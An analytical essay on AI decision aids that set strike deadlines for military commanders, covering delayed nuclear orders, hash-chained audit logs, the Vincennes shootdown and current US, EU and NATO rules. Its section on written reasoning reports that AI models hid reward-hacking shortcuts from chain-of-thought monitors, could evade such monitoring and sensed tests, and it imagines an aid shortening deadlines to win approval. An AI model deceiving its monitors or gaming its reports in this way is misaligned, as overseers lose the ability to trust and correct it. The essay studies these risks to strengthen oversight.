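In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) proposes a way for a president to decide quickly but delay the response. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later became vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A president who is unsure about a warning could order a nuclear response that would begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that had taken off in time and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order.

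| | Launch at once | Do nothing | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The United States retaliates | It may never retaliate | It retaliates, even if the president dies |
| The warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

A president who was certain of an attack could still launch immediately. If the president survived a real attack, waiting would also make it possible to adjust the response once the scale of the attack was clear.

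Winnefeld answers two objections to his plan. The first is that bombers already offer a response the president can recall, but he notes that they are a small part of the force and seldom on alert. The second is that land-based missiles would no longer be useful, but he argues that they would still allow an immediate response and insure against a technical fault in the other weapons. He also distinguishes his plan from Russia's reported "Dead Hand" system, which is automated, because his requires a president to give the order.

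A president could give the order on a false warning and then be unable to cancel it. Winnefeld thinks this extremely unlikely, because it would take a false warning, an order based on it, and then the loss of the whole command system or of the president with no successor at hand. That reasoning works for accidents, which have separate causes, but less well for an attacker who can both forge a warning and cut communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but reply that after a false warning no bombs have fallen, so other means of communication would still work and officials would have hours to use them.

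Perkovich and Vaddi (2021), in *Proportionate Deterrence*, include the idea among their options for avoiding a mistaken launch. They accept that nobody can guarantee cancellation in wartime, but note that a missile already in flight can't be called back. Their first priority is to make the command system more likely to survive, because a delay is useful only if the president's orders can still get through when it ends. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because it creates problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. She points out that a president can already wait out an attack and respond afterwards.

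The Pentagon is carrying out a new nuclear strategy review. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the official in charge wants to put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces to limit the damage they can do. That could ease one source of time pressure, because such strikes are most useful before the enemy fires.

### What a delayed order could do for the battery

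Winnefeld's plan suits retaliation, which can still serve its purpose hours later. The strike on the coastal battery is meant to prevent a launch, so an order that takes effect after the missile has left achieves much less. The commander can still follow the plan in separating the order to prepare from the point of no return, by sending the aircraft at once and setting a place on their route where they must either continue or turn back.

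Someone must then decide what the pilots should do if they hear nothing. Winnefeld's order goes ahead unless the president cancels it, because an enemy might kill the president. A commander who bombs a missile battery seldom faces that danger, so the safer default is for the aircraft to turn back unless the commander confirms the strike. If the enemy jams the radio, the ship may lose the protection of the strike, but a missed cancellation can't lead the pilots to bomb a house.

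A good defence helps a ship in the same way that missiles able to survive a first strike help a country. If the ship can shoot down most incoming missiles, or stay beyond the battery's range, waiting is less dangerous and the commander can use a slower check. Better defences would help even if the aid's deadlines were always accurate.

### The argument from competition

The most common objection to these delays is that an enemy may not adopt them. If one side spends 4 minutes checking a target and the other fires in seconds, the faster side may destroy the slower one's weapons first. ARI concedes that even a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that act at machine speed.

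The objection is right that a faster enemy makes delay more harmful, which raises D. But M stays the same, because bombing the wrong building does as much damage however fast the enemy is. If competition raised D from 20 to 60 in the battery example, the threshold would fall from 0.76 to 0.55. The commander should then check less often, but still check any claim that is about as likely to be false as true. A check that finishes within the window gives the enemy no advantage unless an earlier strike would have achieved more.

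ARI adds that American forces already face delays from slow data links and limited computing power near the front. The few seconds a person needs to check may therefore matter less than a comparison with a perfect machine suggests. Striking without checking also makes dummy launchers more effective.

The 2026 War on the Rocks article makes a political case for restraint. It accepts that Western armies have to match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that Western alliances and public support depend on using force within limits. In its example, an enemy commander is about to leave a known building for an unknown destination, so the deadline is real. But he is also in secret ceasefire talks, and killing him would almost certainly end them, so a check that confirmed the deadline would not settle whether to strike.

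To speed up checking, the article proposes a second AI system that continuously looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each proposed strike. This would be quicker than a human review and could run while the aid was still planning. But it would have the weaknesses of any second model, including errors it shares with the first, and the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

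Speed can also make the other side more dangerous. Perkovich and Vaddi argue that a country that builds weapons to destroy another's nuclear forces before they can fire gives the other a reason to launch on warning. The first country then depends on its enemy's sensors, software and officers to recognise a false alarm, and it has left them less time to do so.

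## What must be logged so that urgency claims can be audited afterwards?

To show whether an AI decision aid tends to set deadlines too early, a log must include every deadline the aid displayed, the evidence behind it and what the enemy then did. The log must be kept by something other than the aid. Staff also need these records to estimate how likely a new claim is to be true when they decide whether to check it. The enemy's later actions are the hardest part to record, because a successful strike on a missile battery destroys the evidence of when it would have fired.

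### What the record holds

For the coastal battery, a useful log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Drone video first shows the raised launcher. |
| 14:01:30 | The commander's screen first shows the aid's claim: launch at 14:13:30, 6 minutes to approve a strike. The recorder stores the model version, its inputs and its full range of forecasts. |
| 14:02:00 | The commander requests a new drone picture, which will take 4 minutes. |
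| 14:03:00 | The aid moves the expected launch to 14:11:00, which leaves 2 minutes to approve. |
| 14:04:30 | The commander approves the strike. |
| 14:06:00 | The drone picture arrives and confirms that the launcher is real. |
| 14:10:30 | The strike destroys the launcher. Nobody knows when it would have fired. |

The revision at 14:03:00 moved the deadline from 14:07:30 to 14:05:00. The drone picture came 90 seconds before the original deadline but a minute after the new one. If the log held only the last figure, an auditor would see only that the commander had 2 minutes and met the deadline. If the log holds every revision and input, the auditor can check whether new information arrived between 14:01:30 and 14:03:00. If none did, the developers have to explain the change.

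The log should store the time to event, the transmission time and the strike time separately, so that an auditor can see which was wrong. It should also keep the aid's output, because language models can answer the same question differently each time, so rerunning the model may not reproduce it.

### Keeping the log out of the aid's reach

If the aid writes its own log, it could date a late recommendation too early or leave out a revision. A slow clock would also hide delays, even without bad intent. A separate recorder should therefore copy the data going into the aid and the picture going to the commander's screen, and timestamp both with its own clock. The aid should not be able to read the log, because it could learn from it when no drone was watching.

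Someone could still edit the log later. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text changes the code. In a hash chain, each code depends on the new entry and on the code before it:

code for entry n = hash(code for entry n − 1, entry n)

A toy version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the code starts at 0 and the log holds three stated windows of 6, 2 and 4 minutes:

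- 0 × 7 + 6 = 6, so the code is 06
- 6 × 7 + 2 = 44, so the code is 44
- 44 × 7 + 4 = 312, so the code is 12

If someone later changes the 2 to a 5, the second code becomes 47 and the last becomes 33 instead of 12. Anyone could find other entries that also give a last code of 12, but there is no known practical way to do this with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

A person who controls the whole store could edit an entry and recalculate all the later codes. If the recorder sends its latest code to another headquarters every minute, any edit to an earlier entry will conflict with a code that the editor cannot reach. If the enemy jams the link for ten minutes, the entries from those ten minutes can be edited without detection. The chain also can't show that an entry was false when the recorder first wrote it. Nor can it restore the original text of an edited entry, so the other headquarters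 needs a full copy as soon as the link allows.

### What the Vincennes tapes revealed

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's radar and command computers.

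| | Tapes, when the first missile left | The ship's own report that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Only a type that all aircraft use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The ship's radar and the airliner's own altitude signal both showed a steady climb, and the crew of another US ship, the Sides, also remembered one. Exact times helped the investigators explain the false figures. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The tapes also recorded the operators' button presses, which showed that one operator had left his identification equipment aimed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground there.

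The Vincennes investigators could not recover the button presses at the positions of the captain and two of his senior officers, because the display system kept no extractable data. A log for an AI decision aid should cover the commander's own screen and record what a distant approver was told about the situation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the admiral who allowed Vincennes to fire on the gunboats did not know that the ship was in Iranian waters.

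In this case the people were wrong even though the machine's data were right. Kahn and colleagues go further and say the combat system identified the aircraft as civilian. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that the system could not identify aircraft types.

The tapes did not settle why the captain fired. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. They also gave different figures for how long the captain had to decide. Crowe put it at less than 5 minutes from when the captain learned of the threat, and Crist put it at less than one minute, as the aircraft came within ten miles. A log therefore needs a fixed definition of when a decision window opens and closes.

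The tapes left the ship by courier on 5 July, and a naval laboratory signed a receipt for them the next day. Nothing suggests that anybody altered them, but the receipt doesn't prove that nobody did. If the ship had sent a hash of the data ashore on 3 July, auditors could have used it to check that the tapes were unchanged.

US missile warning had no comparable record of its equipment's mistakes eight years earlier. Hart and Goldwater could report 3,703 routine conferences over 18 months, but nobody had recorded cases in which computers or communications equipment produced false data before the false alerts of June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that this happened two or three times a year. An estimate like that cannot show whether the faults are becoming more common.

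### Working through an audit

For each alert, an auditor subtracts the actual time to the event from the time the aid stated. If the aid predicted a launch in 12 minutes and the battery fired after 20, the error is −8 minutes. A negative error means the aid understated the time left, which pushes the commander towards haste.

Suppose the log covers 64 alerts in which the battery eventually fired, and the errors in the aid's deadlines have a typical spread of 8 minutes. The auditor also wants to know whether the errors are larger when approval was in doubt. The auditor has to measure doubt using information from before the aid displayed its deadline, because an odd-looking deadline could make a commander hesitate. One such measure is whether the battery stood beside houses, where commanders are more reluctant to bomb.

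| Alerts | Number | Average error | Likely range of the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | −3 minutes | −5 to −1 |
| Beside houses | 32 | −5 minutes | −8 to −2 |
| On open ground | 32 | −1 minute | −4 to +2 |

The aid's deadlines tend to be too early, and chance is unlikely to explain this. The 4-minute difference between the two groups is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 20. The sample is also small. An audit with 32 alerts in each group would detect a true 4-minute difference only about half the time, and would need about 63 in each group to detect it four times out of five.

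A real difference could still have an innocent cause. Houses may block the drone's view and make the forecast less certain. Under the nine-to-one penalty on late forecasts in the earlier example, the aid sets its deadline at the time before which the forecast gives a 1-in-10 chance of launch, so a wider range produces an earlier deadline. The deadline falls 4 minutes before the midpoint of a 10-minute range and 14 minutes before the midpoint of a 35-minute range. Auditors should therefore compare alerts with similar ranges, which they can do only if the log holds the whole forecast. They can also test whether the aid follows the rule, in which case about 6 of the 64 launches should come before the stated deadline.

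The auditor can then separate some of the causes by running the logged inputs through the same model version, first unchanged and then with the houses edited out of the video. Houses do not affect how fast a crew can fire. If the drone's view of the launcher is the same in both versions but the aid consistently gives a shorter deadline when there are houses, it may be adjusting the deadline to win approval.

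Military organisations already score the timing of warnings. US Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 sets ten measures of effectiveness for regional missile warning reports. The measures are blacked out in the released copy, but Hayes infers that they include how long a message takes to reach everyone and how much time remains before impact when the warning goes out. On the second measure, a warning sent 2 minutes into a 9-minute flight would score 7 minutes. The instruction also defines errors, such as reporting a missile that did not exist or failing to report one that did. None of the measures Hayes suggests would test whether stated times tend to be too short. They also concern missiles already in flight, whose arrival shows how much time there actually was.

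### When nobody sees what would have happened

In the worked example, every battery eventually fired. Many real alerts would end in a strike instead, and the remaining alerts are not a fair sample. Suppose the aid's forecast is 10 minutes too early in 40 of 100 alerts and correct in the other 60, so the average error is −4 minutes. The short deadlines hurry the commander into approving 36 of the 40 strikes, compared with 24 of the 60. That leaves 40 alerts without a strike, and only 4 of them had a false deadline. Their average error is:

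4 × (−10) ÷ 40 = −1 minute

The audit would find a quarter of the true lean, because the strikes removed most of the cases in which the false deadline worked.

The auditor cannot calculate an exact error for a forecast about a battery that never fires. If a drone watches the battery for an hour without seeing a launch, a 12-minute forecast was at least 48 minutes too early. Leaving such cases out would hide some of the worst forecasts. Statisticians call such data censored and have standard methods for handling it, but these methods work less well if the crew held fire because of something the commander did, such as jamming the radar.

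Later intelligence can fill some of the gaps. An intercepted order or a captured crew member might reveal that the battery was due to fire at 14:30. Such intelligence is the most direct evidence of what the enemy intended, but it is rare, may arrive months later, and is often held by the enemy. The Vincennes investigators asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and other evidence, but did not have them when they reported.

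When a commander refuses or delays approval, auditors can see what happened without an immediate strike, but these cases are a biased sample because commanders had reasons for holding back. Commanders could reduce this bias by randomly selecting some alerts in which to watch instead of striking. That is acceptable only when waiting is safe, for example when no ship is in range, so the results may not apply to serious alerts, where the aid may be less accurate.

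In an exercise, the team playing the enemy can record its planned launch time in advance, so exercises can provide as many outcomes as the armed forces can afford. But the players may not behave like a real crew, and the aid may behave differently if it detects an exercise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness of being tested is much higher in Google's Argon model, but that it is unclear how much this matters.

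Auditors need to know whether the aid suspects a test as often in real alerts as in exercises. If it does, the suspicion does not help it tell the two apart, and its behaviour in exercises may be a fair guide to its behaviour in real alerts. If it suspects tests in exercises but rarely in real alerts, good exercise results are weak evidence. The aid may also suspect a test during a replay, so auditors should compare the output of each unchanged replay with the output from the original alert. A difference larger than the aid's normal variation would be a warning sign.

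Auditors can run some tests without knowing the outcome. They can use communications logs to measure how long orders took, and they can look for windows that cluster below a limit. Suppose headquarters waives checks for windows under 4 minutes, and the log contains 20 windows between 3 and 4 minutes but 4 between 4 and 5. If a window were equally likely to fall on either side of the limit, the chance of 20 or more out of 24 falling below it would be less than one in a thousand.

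### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armed forces to preserve it in a form people can read, and suggest that purchasing rules could require it to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning behind the 14:03:00 revision included a plan to win approval by shortening the deadline, an auditor would have evidence of motive, which error statistics cannot provide.

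OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be candid. Training does not normally penalise what the model writes there, and it favours reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer. A model may therefore need to write out a plan to carry it out.

Penalising a model's written reasoning, even by accident, can make it less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from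 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The affected run was small and not part of any released model.

Those figures help estimate how often a deadline is false when the reasoning behind it looks innocent. Suppose an aid deliberately shortens 10 of every 100 deadlines. If its reasoning fails to mention 11.2 per cent of these changes, a deadline with innocent-looking reasoning has a 1.2 per cent chance of being false. If it fails to mention 36.4 per cent, the chance is 3.9 per cent. An admission would be strong evidence of deliberate shortening in either case, but the absence of one is less reassuring at the higher omission rate.

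Other kinds of training pressure can have a similar effect. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier study, found that too much pressure taught AI agents to hide their intent while continuing to cheat. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a length penalty that made a model abbreviate its reasoning until readers could no longer be sure what it was about. Armed forces that want short logs should therefore summarise the reasoning afterwards instead of training the aid to write less.

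A model may also be able to conceal its reasoning without such training. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Subtracting three minutes from a forecast is easy, so this drop in performance may give commanders little protection.

If auditors find a plan to shorten a deadline in the model's reasoning and developers penalise the model for writing it, the next version may still plan this without writing it down, making its reasoning less useful to auditors. Developers should instead correct whatever rewarded short deadlines, such as a training score that rises with each approval. Google avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal for this reason.

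### What an audit cannot prevent

An audit examines approvals that commanders have already given, so it cannot stop the first wrong one. If an aid's deadlines ran 3 minutes short on average, with the same 8-minute spread, auditors would need about 56 known outcomes for a four-in-five chance of detecting the error. The Vincennes investigation took 25 days to explain one decision. At the average pace of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces would strike about 8,500 targets in that time. A model update may also make earlier results out of date.

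Even a long, clean record cannot rule out that an aid will misstate a deadline just once, in the most serious crisis. But part of the audit can run during an alert. If no new information had arrived before the 14:03:00 revision, software outside the aid could have flagged the revision within a second, leaving the commander almost 90 seconds to question it before approving the strike.

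## Which of these checks do current rules require?

No published US rule requires anyone to check a deadline that an AI decision aid gives a commander. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy covers weapons but not separate decision aids. Draft legislation in Congress would extend that policy to the aids and require records of how a system selects targets. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify targets as far as is feasible, but a short deadline reduces what is feasible. Rules of engagement, most of which are secret, may require more checks.

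| Safeguard | Current US rule or policy | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor | Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, for missile attacks on North America | Let users cross-check an aid against another source (ICRC) |
| Second AI model | None published | A second AI system that looks for objections to a strike (War on the Rocks) |
| Human analyst | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A person reviews every AI-generated target (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) |
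| Minimum deliberation period | None published | Five seconds, for autonomous weapons (ARI) |
| Log | Weapons must use data sources that staff can audit | Records of target-selection data and logic (Senate draft) |

### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this phrase unchanged, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for those talks, the US government said the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the mission. The directive sets no minimum time, so a two-second approval in one case could meet the standard that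 a ten-minute approval fails in another.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software within a weapon that points out targets, ranks them or times the shot. A countdown from the Patriot air defence system's own software would therefore fall under the directive, while the same countdown from a separate planning tool would not, even if it hurried the commander just as much.

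Some of the directive's requirements would be useful for decision aids. Relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources, and the display must give clear feedback on the system's status. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or ask for more input. This rule limits how long the weapon can act but does not give anyone time to think.

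New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised defences that fire at equipment rather than people to protect bases, vehicles or ships from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption for these defences depends on a purpose officials documented in advance, so a short countdown during an alert cannot qualify a weapon for it.

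Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending the directive to decision aids. Under their proposal, the military would name one person accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. A person would review each target at every stage, and lawyers would review the aid as they do a new weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who calls this a "big change" and says the military used many such aids to plan strikes in Iran.

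That draft would clearly cover an aid that predicts a launch and recommends an air strike. But extending the directive would not by itself produce an independent check, because an officer who looks only at the aid's own map before approving the strike has arguably exercised human judgment. To require an independent check, the new guidelines would have to specify where the officer's evidence must come from.

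The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well the current version works, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

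### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, sets up a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework could test whether an aid's deadlines tend to be too short, but a general duty to assess models does not guarantee such a test. The act also creates a committee on advanced AI, whose work includes proposing guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", according to the Institute for Law & AI. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* notes that the Pentagon must also tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, though this requirement does not prevent waivers.

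The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), goes further. It would require that people can supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also create a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an analyst caught a false deadline before the commander approved a strike, that could count as a near miss, and other units could learn from it. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

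A record of why the system selected a target might not include every deadline the system displayed. Auditors would need Congress or the Pentagon to specify that the record must cover timing too.

Liang describes several rival Senate bills, including Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June. Much of Kelly's bill went into the committee's draft. Liang mentions no minimum decision time in the draft or any of the bills, so the five-second rule appears to remain an advocacy group's proposal.

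None of the 2027 provisions is law yet. A Senate vote to begin debate on its version failed 50 to 46 in July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release a combined bill within days. The House draft gives the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate's, and the combined bill may follow either draft or drop these provisions.

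Rules on reporting after a strike also have gaps. At the September hearing on military AI, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International pointed out that the Pentagon does not have to state in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for a system to manage data on civilian harm. Without such data, investigators would struggle to connect a series of mistaken strikes to the short deadlines given by one AI system.

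### Nuclear command

US policy on AI in nuclear command mostly protects human control over the decision to launch. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The Senate's draft for 2027 would turn part of this into a ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate's draft leaves that out.

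A ban on AI launch decisions would not cover a false deadline. If an AI system wrongly told a president that four minutes remained and the president then ordered a launch, a person would still have made the decision. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as carrying it out, and estimating the time to impact informs that decision. The Biden administration put similar wording into guidance that accompanied a 2024 security memorandum. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Even the Pentagon's broader promise did not specify what the person in the loop must check, or against which sensors.

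### The duty to verify a target

A 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, obliges people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified it, but the 2023 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and other circumstances at the time. Lawyers judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they made the decision.

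Suppose the aid gives the commander in the coastal battery case a 2-minute deadline to approve a strike, and a drone needs 4 minutes to get a new picture. Waiting for the picture may not be feasible if the deadline is right, but if the commander really has 10 minutes, waiting was feasible and the false deadline ruled it out. A commander who reasonably believed the aid has probably not broken the law, even if the strike hits a house, so in practice the aid has determined how much checking the law required.

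The treaty's wording concerns the target, not the time available. But commanders can't work out which checks are feasible without knowing how much time they have, so there is a good argument that the duty includes at least a quick test of the deadline. Comparing the aid's strike time with a table of past strikes takes seconds, so it is feasible even in a two-minute window.

The duty also begins before any alert. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and have their forces use the available technical means to identify them. A force that bought an AI aid without providing another way to test its claims would therefore have a weaker excuse when it ran out of time.

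A check can still matter after a commander approves a strike, because the protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In the sample log for the battery, the drone picture arrived 90 seconds after the commander approved the strike and four and a half minutes before it hit. If the picture had shown a construction crane instead of a launcher, the commander would have had to call off the aircraft.

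How much a false deadline matters legally depends on why force is lawful. During a war, an enemy missile battery is a lawful target whether it will fire in 12 minutes or next week. A false deadline matters mainly because it removes the chance to confirm that the launcher is real, or to wait until people have left the houses nearby. Outside a war, a country that strikes first in self-defence usually has to show that an attack was imminent. The estimated time until the attack is then part of the legal case for the strike, and a wrong figure could leave it without a justification.

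### European and NATO rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements that the American policies lack. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies and agencies that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people with the right training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for biometric systems.

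The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force could therefore need two people to confirm a face match before questioning someone, while an army using similar software to find a bombing target would have no such duty under the act. For the two-person rule to work as a check on a commander's deadline, the two officers would need separate evidence instead of the same screen. The act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for military use, since intelligence about when a battery was due to fire can arrive much later.

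NATO's 2021 principles for military AI and two British policy documents do not appear to set a minimum decision time or require a second source for a deadline. The NATO principles call for human responsibility and for systems that people can understand and trace, but they leave the details to member states. In Britain, a 2022 policy statement promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers AI beyond weapons and requires project teams to assess and manage its risks.

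### Speed and flexible judgment, or binding minimums?

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force that adopts AI at "wartime speed". It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The June memorandum adds that earlier governments slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy", and that rival states meanwhile used military AI with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

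There is a serious military case for flexible wording. It lets a ship's captain respond at once to an incoming missile and a planning staff take days over a fixed target. ARI wants a legal minimum, but its essay also describes the advantages of acting faster than an enemy and of machines that keep working when the enemy jams communications. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as AI improves.

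The June memorandum also contains two orders that could help with checking. It directs the military to buy advanced models from several suppliers. One of these could serve as a second model, but the memorandum does not require staff to compare the models' estimates. It also directs that no company should be able to materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Auditors could then know which version of an aid produced each deadline.

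One argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones are followed unevenly. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. A 2021 memo had set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow them, and some were at an early stage. But officials on four said their requirements did not align with the principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The GAO's Alissa Czyz stressed that the memo was not a department instruction.

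The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy without a vote in Congress. ARI argues that delaying rules makes them harder to impose, because programmes gain political supporters and the armed forces come to depend on the systems they have.

Congress could set a binding minimum without specifying a number of seconds. It could require that at least one estimate of the time to event reach the commander without passing through the aid, and that a separate recorder keep every deadline the aid displays. If the separate estimate were ready before the alert, neither rule would delay a captain under attack, and both would still apply when the aid gave a window of two minutes. Most of the cost would be for equipment and analysts. The Pentagon could reasonably ask for an exception when jamming leaves the aid as the only source, and Congress could require a report each time the exception is used, as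 it already does when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09.
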